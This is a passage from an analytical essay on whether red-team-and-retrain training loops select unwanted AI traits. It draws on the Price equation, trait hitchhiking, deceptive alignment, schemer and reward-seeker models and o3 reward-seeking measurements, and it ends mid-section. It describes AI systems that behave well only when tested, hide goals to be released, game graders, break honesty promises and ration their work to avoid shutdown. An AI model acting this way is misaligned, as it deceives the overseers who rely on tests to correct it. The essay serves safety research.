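Those figures assume that the screen keeps working. Dropping candidates that fail the screen is a form of selection, so using it repeatedly favours candidates that pass both the screen and the ordinary tests, whatever they do elsewhere. The developer then needs a further test, whose results the loop doesn't use, to find out how the candidates really behave.

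### When retraining also changes the candidates

Retraining alters candidates as well as choosing among them, so the second term, transmission, also matters. Suppose that after each round's choice, retraining repairs 5% of the misbehaving candidates. In the first round, selection adds 0.11 percentage points to the misbehaving share and transmission removes 0.055, so the trait still spreads, but at half the speed. Once the share reaches 50%, the two terms cancel at 2.6 points each and the share stops growing. To eliminate the trait, the developer would have to repair at least 10% of the misbehaving candidates in each round.

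Retraining can also spoil candidates that behaved well, for example by teaching them a shortcut that works only on the tests.

| Effect of retraining in each round | Misbehaving share after 44 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | Nearly all |
| Repairs 5% of misbehaving candidates | 9% | Half |
| Repairs 10% of misbehaving candidates | Just under 1% | None |
| Spoils 1% of well-behaved candidates | 94% | Nearly all |

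In the last case, the misbehaving share passes one-half in the 22nd round instead of the 44th, because selection multiplies the small, steady supply of new cases of misbehaviour.

Whether a change counts as selection depends on what we treat as the candidates, which Gardner calls the unit of selection. GPT-Red's self-play loop retrains a few models instead of choosing among a hundred. If the unit is a whole model, a loop with one defender has no alternatives to select from, so the entire change is transmission. The same change is selection if the unit is a single answer the model might give, because training makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

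Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects the equation to a single set of weights. He starts with a population of slightly different settings and lets the differences shrink. The slope of fitness against each weight then becomes the gradient that ordinary training follows, so the selection term becomes a gradient step. Frank groups changes that don't come from the current slope into a term he calls bias. These include the effect of momentum, a common technique that keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier updates. Momentum could keep strengthening a trait for a while after the reward has stopped favouring it.

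### Traits that the reward never targeted

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to language models during reinforcement learning. Their unit is a prompt together with one possible answer. Its fitness is the probability that the model gives that answer after an update, divided by the probability before. The equation's transmission term is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. They call a trait a hitchhiker if selection makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it.

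The first simulation was small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined how likely each answer was to earn reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward rule was the same throughout.

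#### Copying the user's suggestion

The first experiment with a real model used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included an answer suggested by the user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it agreed with the user. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90%, and trained another group of models without suggestions. They did three runs for each condition, each with 100 updates and 12,800 answers.

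They then tested the models on 512 other questions in which the user always suggested a wrong answer. They measured how often a model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the user suggested a different wrong one. The difference is 0 if suggestions have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with suggestions that were right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At the end, suggestions had almost no influence on models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions.

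The dividing line makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that cannot do the sum doubles its score by copying a suggestion that is right half the time, but gains nothing by copying one that is right a quarter of the time.

#### Patterns inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also looked at traits that do not appear in the text. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They tracked 15 of the 32,768 features: five that correlated with correct answers before training, five that correlated with wrong answers, and five that had almost no correlation with either. To keep the transmission term at zero, they measured the features in a layer that training could not alter.

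Although the reward depended only on the final number, features that had correlated with correct answers generally became more active over 20 updates, and those that had correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates. The unrelated features stayed close to their starting levels.

The equation fitted both experiments well. In the first, its running total ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In the second, the calculated and measured changes at each update correlated at 0.98. The equation is an identity, so a good fit is expected. The fit mainly shows that a sample of answers is large enough to estimate the terms, and it is less informative than the fact that the traits changed at all.

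The method needs the model's probabilities after an update, so it can account for a change that has already happened but cannot forecast the next one, which limits its use for safety. Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only in the finished model. Internal traits are harder to track because an update may change how the model represents them. Freezing the relevant layers avoids this problem in an experiment but may be impractical in real training. The two experiments used small models and short runs, and neither involved a dangerous trait.

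### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A covariance shows that a trait is associated with success, but not that it causes success. In a later paper on the chain rule, Frank makes the same point about this whole family of equations, which describe change but have no causal meaning without further assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection of a trait, which means that those that have it do better on average, from selection for a trait, which requires that having it causes them to do better.

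Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates this with hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals with hearts outlived animals without them, so there was selection *of* both pumping and thumping. Only pumping kept the animals alive, so there was selection *for* pumping but not for thumping.

Sober also uses a toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower at each lower level. The toy holds balls of different sizes and colours. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small.

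Soubki and colleagues give two animal examples of hitchhiking, which differ in Sober's terms. In an experiment that began in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats, so there was selection of floppy ears but not selection for them. The other example is the long-tailed widowbird. When researchers glued extra feathers to some males' tails, those males mated more successfully. This suggests that long tails helped to cause reproductive success, which would make this a case of selection for long tails, although Soubki and colleagues treat the long tail as a mere correlate of fitness.

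Their arithmetic experiment contains both kinds of trait. When suggestions were right half the time, copying them earned the model more reward, so training selected for copying. Following wrong suggestions never earned reward, but it spread too because the model had no good way to tell wrong suggestions from right ones and learned to copy both.

#### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection can support this distinction when two traits always occur together. His example is frogs that snap at flies. If every small black dot around a frog is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will eat equally well, so in his view selection cannot be for one trait rather than the other.

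A breeder could say which of two linked traits she is selecting for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell at market. The plants that fetch the best prices may also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is her aim. Natural selection has no aims, so on Fodor's view, nothing about it settles which trait it favours.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober sets it out in four steps:

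1. If there was selection for one trait and not the other, then certain claims about what would have happened had the traits come apart must be true.
2. Those claims can be true only if selection has intentions or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no intentions.
4. There are no such laws.

It would follow that there is never selection for just one of two traits that always occur together. Sober accepts the first and third steps but argues that the second and fourth cannot both be true. Biologists have general models of when selection favours a trait. One, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, implies that in certain populations with too many males, there will be selection for producing daughters. These models are mathematical truths, not discoveries about nature. If such truths count as laws, the fourth step is false. If they don't, the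 second is false, because the models still support claims about what would have happened.

His more practical reply is that experiments can separate the traits. One could muffle an animal's heart while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while keeping the noise. Geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together. They disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals do.

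In a response to their critics, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that one of two traits equally correlated with fitness may cause success while the other does not, and that scientists can find out which. They insist that natural selection cannot distinguish them, because it runs no experiments and the correlations are the same. They add that if "selected for" means "causes success", then selection for a trait cannot explain success. This last point seems weak, because the thing to be explained is why a trait is common now, and its effect on success in earlier generations can explain that.

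Fodor's own view of the sorting toy also counts against his argument. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes him as accepting that the toy's mechanism makes it select for shape and not colour. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not likewise determine which trait is selected for.

In a training loop, the mechanism is the grader and the tasks, and the developer can inspect both. But part of Fodor's objection applies to training. If two traits occur together in every test, the scores cannot favour one over the other. OpenAI's staff act as the loop's breeder, but that doesn't help much because the trait they say they wanted may not be the one that earned the reward. For example, nobody wanted the attacker to earn reward by getting a reply in Chinese characters.

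### Tests that pull two traits apart

A letter in the London Review of Books quotes another of Fodor's questions, whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two traits coincide on snow but would separate on brown ground, where a white bear would no longer match.

A defender that resists all of GPT-Red's attacks raises a similar question. It may resist because the instructions come from a stranger or because they read like GPT-Red's attacks. As long as every training attack has both features, the two habits earn the same reward. The developer can separate them with two further kinds of test:

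- a stranger's instruction in wording that no earlier attack used, which the defender should ignore;
- a legitimate request from the user in the style of a GPT-Red attack, which the defender should carry out.

A defender that goes by the source gets both right. One that goes by the style gets both wrong.

The arithmetic experiment gives some evidence that this approach works in training too. Soubki and colleagues used the same reward rule in every condition and changed only how often the user's suggestion was right. When copying the suggestion did no better than guessing, the model did not develop a habit of copying.

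The loop with 100 candidates shows roughly how much variety the tests need. Suppose each round includes some tests of a new kind that the misbehaving candidate fails half the time, while the other candidates still pass 90% of all tests. If the new tests make up a tenth of the total, the misbehaving candidate passes 95% overall, and its share takes 85 rounds to reach one-half instead of 44. If they make up more than a fifth, it passes less often than the others and its share shrinks. Variety may have a drawback, since *Physics of RL* suggests from a toy model that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

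#### Overfitting to known attacks

A defender overfits when it learns details of its training attacks that don't carry over to new ones. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and reward depends on the tests that produced the scores. Recognising a particular phrase has a high covariance with reward if most attacks contain the phrase, and none if attackers stop using it. An attacker outside the company has good reason to stop using phrases that no longer work.

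To reveal the problem, the developer needs attacks that differ in whatever feature the defender might be relying on, such as their wording, where they enter or the kind of task they interrupt. More attacks of the same kind will not reveal it, because the defender passes those too.

#### Recognising a test

Behaving well can be even harder to separate from behaving well only when the situation looks like a test. A model with the second trait passes every test that it recognises, including a held-out one, so neither selection nor screening works against what it does in ordinary use. A model could acquire this trait as a habit, without planning to deceive anyone, if caution earned reward only in artificial inboxes with invented companies.

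To judge how serious the problem is, the developer has to measure how often a model suspects a test both during tests and during ordinary tasks. Suppose one model suspects a test in 90% of tests and 85% of ordinary tasks. A habit of behaving well whenever it suspects a test would also make it behave well in most ordinary tasks. Suppose another model suspects a test in 60% of tests but only 2% of ordinary tasks. The same habit would improve many of its test results and almost none of its ordinary behaviour. The developer can also build tests from real tasks and compare the model's behaviour in them with its behaviour for users.

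#### Penalising the trait

Once a developer can measure an unwanted trait, it could subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues propose:

reward = task reward − λ × trait score

Here λ sets how heavily the trait is penalised. The penalty changes the covariance directly, so a large enough λ removes the advantage of answers that show the trait. However, the penalty acts only on what the trait score detects. More generally, retraining against a visible fault can remove the sign of a problem without removing its cause.

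### Processes that outlast their participants

When a developer finds an unwanted trait in a model, whether discarding that model helps depends on what produced the trait. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a class of processes in which removing a participant changes little. They involve several agents and tend to play out the same way whichever agents carry out the steps.

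Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times without affecting where the group ends up. He observes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave.

Critch's more serious examples are stories in which companies automate their work until people have lost control of the economy. In one version, software replaces managers first, and companies abandon the banks for digital currencies. In another, software replaces engineers first. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. The stories all end the same way because competition keeps favouring faster production, whoever does the producing. Critch calls this pressure a control loop because it keeps the process on course when the details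 change. He thinks some such processes could protect people, and gives competition between providers of AI regulation as an example.

A process of this kind need not resist being stopped. If the walkers agree to eat at home, nothing pushes them on towards the restaurant, but they are still hungry and may well set out again an hour later. In Critch's stories, people eventually find the companies impossible to stop. By then, the companies have well-defended facilities and people depend on what they make, so the competitive pressure that started the process is not the only obstacle.

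Replacing GPT-Red or deleting one of its defenders would not change the tasks, the goals or the graders. The next attacker would train under the same scoring and could find the same trick if that scoring still counted Chinese characters as pictograms. Other pressures come from outside the loop. Customers want more capable browser agents, and criminals keep looking for ways to misuse those agents. If one company stopped running its loop, its competitors would still have both reasons to run theirs.

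In the loop with 100 candidates, a purge may achieve little. Suppose the developer removes the one misbehaving candidate before the first round, but retraining still makes 1% of the well-behaved candidates misbehave in every round. After one round, one candidate in a hundred misbehaves again. The share that misbehaves then passes one-half in the 23rd round instead of the 22nd. To keep that share down, the developer would have to change the tests that favour the trait or the retraining that produces it.

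## Checking whether the loop has trained a model that plans to pass

In the loop with 100 candidates, the misbehaving models didn't need a goal to spread. They spread because the tests missed their fault. Training might also produce a model that has a goal, understands that a test decides what happens to it, and behaves well in the test for that reason. A process without goals can produce something that has them. For example, natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, yet it produced people, who make their own plans and sometimes decide not to have children.

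*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds a general argument on this possibility. Training searches possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search possible actions for one that serves some goal. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, which is close to a planner as defined above.

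### When training favours a planner over habits

Training can produce fixed habits or a planner that works out what to do as each situation arises. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but chess has far too many positions for that, so strong chess programs search ahead during the game.

Hubinger and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose that a task has N kinds of situation, each needing a different response, and that training can apply P bits of optimization in all. Building a planner that contributes x bits of its own in any situation uses up f(x) of those bits, and training divides the rest among N sets of habits:

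bits applied in each situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

As an invented example, suppose each bit of planning takes 50 bits of training. If those 50 bits were used to train habits instead, they would provide 5 bits for each of 10 situations, but only half a bit for each of 100. One bit of planning applies in full to every situation, so planning is the better use of training once there are more than 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that no habit is useful in more than one kind of situation.

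A preference for simple networks also favors planners. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training might produce the method even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on computing time works against planners because they search while in use. Since gradient descent moves in small steps, a half-built planner must already be of some use for training to finish it, like Hora's subassemblies.

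In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected planners to arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reported planning-like behaviour in agents whose designers gave them no world model. GPT-Red's attacker probably plans within an attempt, as does a defender working on a long task. The main open question for this loop is therefore which goals those plans serve.

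### A goal that matches only during training

Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward, and you could tell them apart only in a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may even favor the wrong goal, because the wrong goal can be quicker to act on. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain.

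Another of their examples shows how a planner with the wrong goal could pass every test. A robot on a small grid earns reward for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and training can change it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three. A robot that knows all this will go to A until training ends.

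Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

- The model has a goal that reaches beyond the next change to its weights.
- It can tell that training selects it for something, and has some idea what that is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something the model does.

A defender could easily expect the threat of modification to end, since developers normally stop changing a model's weights once they release it. It could also learn what training selects for, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI. It is harder to explain why a defender would have a goal that extends across updates. Hubinger and colleagues think training would most plausibly encourage one if actions in one episode had lasting effects on later episodes. GPT-Red's self-play uses a new conversation and new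 files each round, so what a defender does in one round affects the next only through the weights. Training therefore does little to encourage such a goal, although one could still arise as a by-product.

They also considered whether adversarial training, which is what a red-team-and-retrain loop does, could prevent the problem. The attacker would look for situations in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions. If training finds simpler goals first, it may have to rule out very many wrong goals before it reaches the right one. There are about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, and about a trillion shorter than 40. The model might also work out what training rewards before training has corrected its goal. From then on it would pass because passing served its own goal, and further attacks would find no failures to correct.

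### Whether reward has to become a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that trained systems need not pursue reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which results in a collection of habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses his example of a robot that reaches for rubbish whenever it sees some in front of it. Reward for collecting rubbish produced this behavior, but the robot can have the habit without any concept of reward.

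Such habits are easy to mistake for reward-seeking when they exploit a flaw in the scoring. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with the example of a game-playing boat that spins in circles. The spinning earns a high reward that nobody intended, but the boat has no concept of what scores it. Conversely, a coding model can seek reward without doing anything wrong. It might think about faking its test results, decide that a grader would probably notice, and do the work properly. So the fact that GPT-Red's attacker earned reward by getting a reply in Chinese characters does not by itself show that it had reasoned about the grader.

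Turner's argument shows that training can reward a system for years without making it want reward, but it doesn't rule out that training could sometimes do so. A large language model also starts with far more knowledge of graders than a robot that collects rubbish.

### Whether evolution is a good guide

Another researcher, Quintin Pope, objects to the comparison with human evolution. Genes specify the brain's layout and learning rules, but people learn most of what they know during their lives, and their genes record none of it. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections directly. Whitelam and colleagues proved a match between mutation and gradient descent, but this doesn't resolve Pope's objection, because they mutated the network's own weights, and genes are not a brain's weights.

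Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same difference. In evolution, the design for the brain has to pass through DNA, which they call an information funnel. The funnel favours compact designs, and a planner is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Ordinary training has no such funnel, which is one reason to expect fewer planners from it. They call their comparison with evolution an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

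Early humans couldn't discover that genes existed, so they couldn't have adopted evolution's "goal" or pretended to. A language model can read about reward and graders, which makes it easier for the model to learn what its developers want, but also to pretend to share their goals. Pope's objection therefore means that human evolution is not a guide to how likely the problem is, though people are still one example of it happening. The rest of the evidence has to come from experiments on trained networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, observed them in over 250 new environments, and identified salient features as one driver of the agents' behavior.

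### Three motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris try to cover habits, reward-seeking and deceptive alignment with a single model. They treat an AI system as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that influence what it does, and ask which patterns cause their own selection. Their causal graph for a coding agent runs roughly like this:

action → tests passed and a good score from a judge model → reward → the pattern gains influence → it still has influence after release → long-term effects on the world

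We can predict how strongly training favours a motive by finding its aim on the graph and checking whether pursuing that aim would also lead to the pattern being kept. The answer can depend on what the system can do. Suppose its aim is a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, and training won't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best way to get a high number is to pass the tests, so training will strengthen the motive.

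Three kinds of motive can do equally well on this graph.

| Motive | Why it earns full reward | What it may do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking: wants reward, or influence itself | Reward is what causes selection | Probably keeps doing whatever seems likely to score well or keep it in use |
| Scheming: wants something that influence would make possible | It must first survive training | Seeks long-term power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal |
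| A patchwork of narrow drives | Together, the drives cover every situation in training | Depends entirely on the drives |

The table leaves out the motive the developer intended because graders make mistakes. If one test in a coding task is wrong, a model that wants to do what the developer meant will fail that test, while a model with any of the other motives will pass it. The intended motive earns as much reward as the others only where the grader always rewards what the developer intended.

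#### What the model was like before training

Since several motives do equally well, the reward can't decide among them, and the outcome depends partly on where training starts. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis that was unlikely at first may remain unlikely after the evidence has favoured it. They list several influences on the starting point:

- Language models imitate human writing, and much of their behaviour still comes from it. Many probably never try certain tricks that would have earned reward.
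- There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming.
- A schemer has to work out each time why it should cooperate. A penalty on computing time therefore favours direct reward-seeking, and favours narrow habits even more.
- A schemer that never needs to do anything except earn reward may lose its original goal through disuse.
- Developers can describe the intended motive so prominently that training starts close to it.

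Some of these influences oppose others, and nobody has measured their relative strength. Early luck may also matter. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" training, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that reward can evaluate only the motives a model acts on.

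Developers can also bring the reward and the intended motive closer together with inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that it may take a particular shortcut, so that taking it no longer means disobeying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this as one reason fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

### How repeated testing can favour a model that wants to be released

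Developers also test a model after training and change the training if they dislike the result. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this. Such testing puts a simple reward-seeker at a disadvantage. A developer can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, which credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful, such as forwarding a user's password. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developer will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to be released refuses, because accepting would prevent its release.

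Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 candidate models. Ninety have the intended motive, nine seek reward and one wants to be released. An honest test catches a reward-seeker 80% of the time and wrongly fails any other candidate 5% of the time. After three such tests, the expected numbers are 90 × 0.95³ ≈ 77 models with the intended motive, 9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.07 reward-seekers and 1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 models that want to be released. The tests have cut the share of candidates with a bad motive from 10% to about 1.2%. But models that want to be released, and hide it, have risen from a tenth of those bad candidates to more than nine-tenths.

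The calculation assumes that a schemer never reveals itself. In practice, a schemer may mistake a decoy for a real opportunity or plan badly, and the developer may be able to examine its internal activity. But developers who keep retraining against whatever their tests reveal may make the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise tests, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

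OpenAI's release loop includes this kind of selection, but its held-out tests would not distinguish a model that resists attacks because that is the right thing to do from one that resists them in order to be released.

In May 2026, Mallen added that the model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection affects what it wants, which may matter more than anything the model includes. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection in the distant past. Mallen expects something similar once AI systems can keep memories, communicate with one another and stay coherent for long periods. Their motives could then change after release, when the training graph no longer applies. Browser agents with lasting memory would be an early place to look for such changes.

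### What happened as o3 trained

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition takes Turner's objection into account, because a habit that happens to earn reward would not change with those beliefs.

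Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest experiment, but capable models may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 suspected one and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers therefore trained the models further to change their beliefs. They had a language model write articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each party's preference had its own set of about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what people and graders favour but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

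Putting two authorities in conflict solved a problem from early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from such documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style. A model that hears only about the grader could likewise assume that users want the same thing. The measure is therefore a difference:

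gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when the two are swapped

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please.

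They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with another authority's. The size of this trend varied across evaluations. Training made comparatively little difference when the conflict was between two other authorities.

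In a further test, a model had promised to be honest with a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so the later version usually did what it thought the grader wanted, even though its developers didn't want it. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the later one.

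Training a model to exploit flaws in its scoring had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, this raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The boat example shows that exploiting flaws doesn't require reward-seeking, but in this language model, exploiting flaws seems to have encouraged reward-seeking.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to base its actions on the grader's approval. They don't show how common this is in released models, which also receive safety training. The documents may have been more persuasive about one authority than another without anyone noticing. The definition deliberately covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it to protect another goal, so the o3 results don't show deceptive alignment, which requires a goal that extends beyond the next update.

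vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking is evidently not an automatic result of reinforcement learning, though the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain why.

Evidence from inside other models points towards o3's pattern. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model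 was using the representation.

### Whether varied attacks make reward-seeking more likely

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest why o3 might have changed as it did. The toy model divides an AI's attempts into those where it reasons about what will earn reward and those where it just does the task. Both approaches succeed more often with practice, and the more successful one becomes more common, much as the fake system notices did in the pool of attack emails. On a single task, reasoning about reward can become the more common approach because it works better from the start or because it improves faster.

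With many tasks, it also matters how well a lesson from one task carries over to the others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, reasoning about reward initially appears in 0.1% of attempts, and its higher success rate multiplies its odds by 1.2 each round. This advantage disappears after ten rounds, when ordinary habits succeed just as often.

On one task, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, so the share reaches 0.6%. Suppose there are 41 tasks, and a round on each of the others adds a tenth as much growth as a round on the task itself. Each round across all the tasks then counts as 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 rounds on one task. If habits have to develop separately for each task and still need ten rounds to catch up, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and the share reaches 90%. If habits also carried over between tasks, they would catch up sooner and the advantage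 would shrink or vanish.

*Physics of RL* finds that the rarer a tendency is at the start, the more task variety it needs to take over. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the slope were one-half, a tendency 100 times rarer would need 10 times as many tasks. In simulations where the tasks differed from one another, reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills.

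The post acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. It treats each attempt as either entirely reasoning about reward or entirely just doing the task, and it assumes that skill gained from the second kind doesn't help the first. One reader objected that reward-seeking may depend on ordinary skill in each task, in which case training might do better to improve that skill and skip the reasoning about reward. The post proposes settling such questions by experimenting on language models. Researchers would set the starting tendency to reason about reward and the advantage of doing so, then train on more or fewer tasks.

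Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes a more quantitative approach. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures that favour misaligned traits.

If *Physics of RL* is right about variety, a red-team-and-retrain loop might favour reward-seeking, because its attacks are deliberately varied. This inference depends on what kind of variety matters. GPT-Red's attacks differ in wording, place of entry and aim, but the defender usually earns reward in the same way, by ignoring a stranger's instruction and finishing the user's task. One habit could handle nearly all of them. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, N is the number of situations that need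 different responses, so a thousand attacks that need the same response hardly raise it. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect a patchwork of drives to be enough if developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward.

By this reasoning, the danger would grow more with the variety of the scoring than with the variety of the attacks. The attacker seems more likely than the model it attacks to be a reward-seeker, because its goals change from task to task and it must also pass validity checks. A production model such as GPT-5.6 also faces varied scoring, but mainly from its many other training tasks. If it became a reward-seeker there, it could seek reward when attacked too, and the loop would then reward it for correctly guessing what the grader will score highly.

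*Puria's Shortform* (2026) argues for humility about predicting how changes to training affect motives, particularly when adversarial training is involved. In this loop, variety exposes more of the wrong goals that Hubinger and colleagues worried about, but it may also reward a general interest in the grader.

### What a tester can measure

Testers could easily adapt Højmark and colleagues' experiment to the defender. They could teach one copy that the grader rewards finishing the user's task even if a secret leaks, while OpenAI's leadership wants secrets kept, and teach another copy the reverse. They would then count how often each copy leaks a secret when an injection makes leaking the easiest way to finish the task. Repeating this on versions saved throughout the loop would show whether the difference between the two copies' leak rates grows.

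To find out whether the variety of the attacks is responsible, they could train three defenders with the same amount of computing power:

- one on a single kind of attack, with one rule for scoring;
- one on many kinds of attack, with the same rule;
- one on many kinds of attack, with rules that differ between tasks.

If only the last defender develops a large gap, varied attacks are not the problem. If the second defender develops one too, varied attacks contribute to the problem, even though they are the loop's main strength.

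Neither experiment separates a model that wants reward from a model that wants to be released. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can instil other beliefs, and one of these could be about when training ends. Testers could use documents to convince one copy of the model that developers go on correcting models after release, and another that a released model's weights never change again. They would then give both copies a chance to misbehave in what looks like ordinary use. If the model behaves well only to avoid being changed, the second copy should misbehave more often.

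Several results would count against the worry that the model plans to pass. The gap could stay flat through a long training run on a frontier model, as it apparently did in Olmo 3. The model could behave the same whether or not it believed that training was over. Removing its internal representation of the grader, if it has one, could leave its resistance to attacks unchanged. Another good score on held-out attacks would count for very little, because a model that plans to pass would also score well.

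Testers would also have to check that a null result is real. Højmark and colleagues found that in some environments their models seldom recalled the beliefs they had learned, and a belief that isn't recalled can't change behaviour. A null result could also come from running too few trials. With 300 trials of each copy, the margin of error on the gap between copies is up to about 8 percentage points, so even if the measured gap is zero, the model could still leak a few more secrets per hundred tasks when it believes the grader won't penalise this. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 trials of each copy.

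## Checking whether the loop itself plans across rounds

A defender that plans to pass its tests is only one part of the loop. If the loop as a whole planned, it could have reasons to influence its own tests, training data and budget, and to keep itself running, even if its goal were harmless.

A hypothetical loop aims to fix as many failures as possible over its lifetime. It starts with 60 known failures, product changes add 4 more after every round, and the staff will shut it down after the first round in which it fixes fewer than 10. If it fixes everything it finds, it fixes 60 in the first round and 4 in the second, and the staff then shut it down at a total of 64. If it fixes at most 10 per round, it lasts ten rounds and fixes 96, but criminals can use the failures it is saving for later. A loop that looked only one round ahead would fix all 60 at once.

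### Why a planner would want to continue

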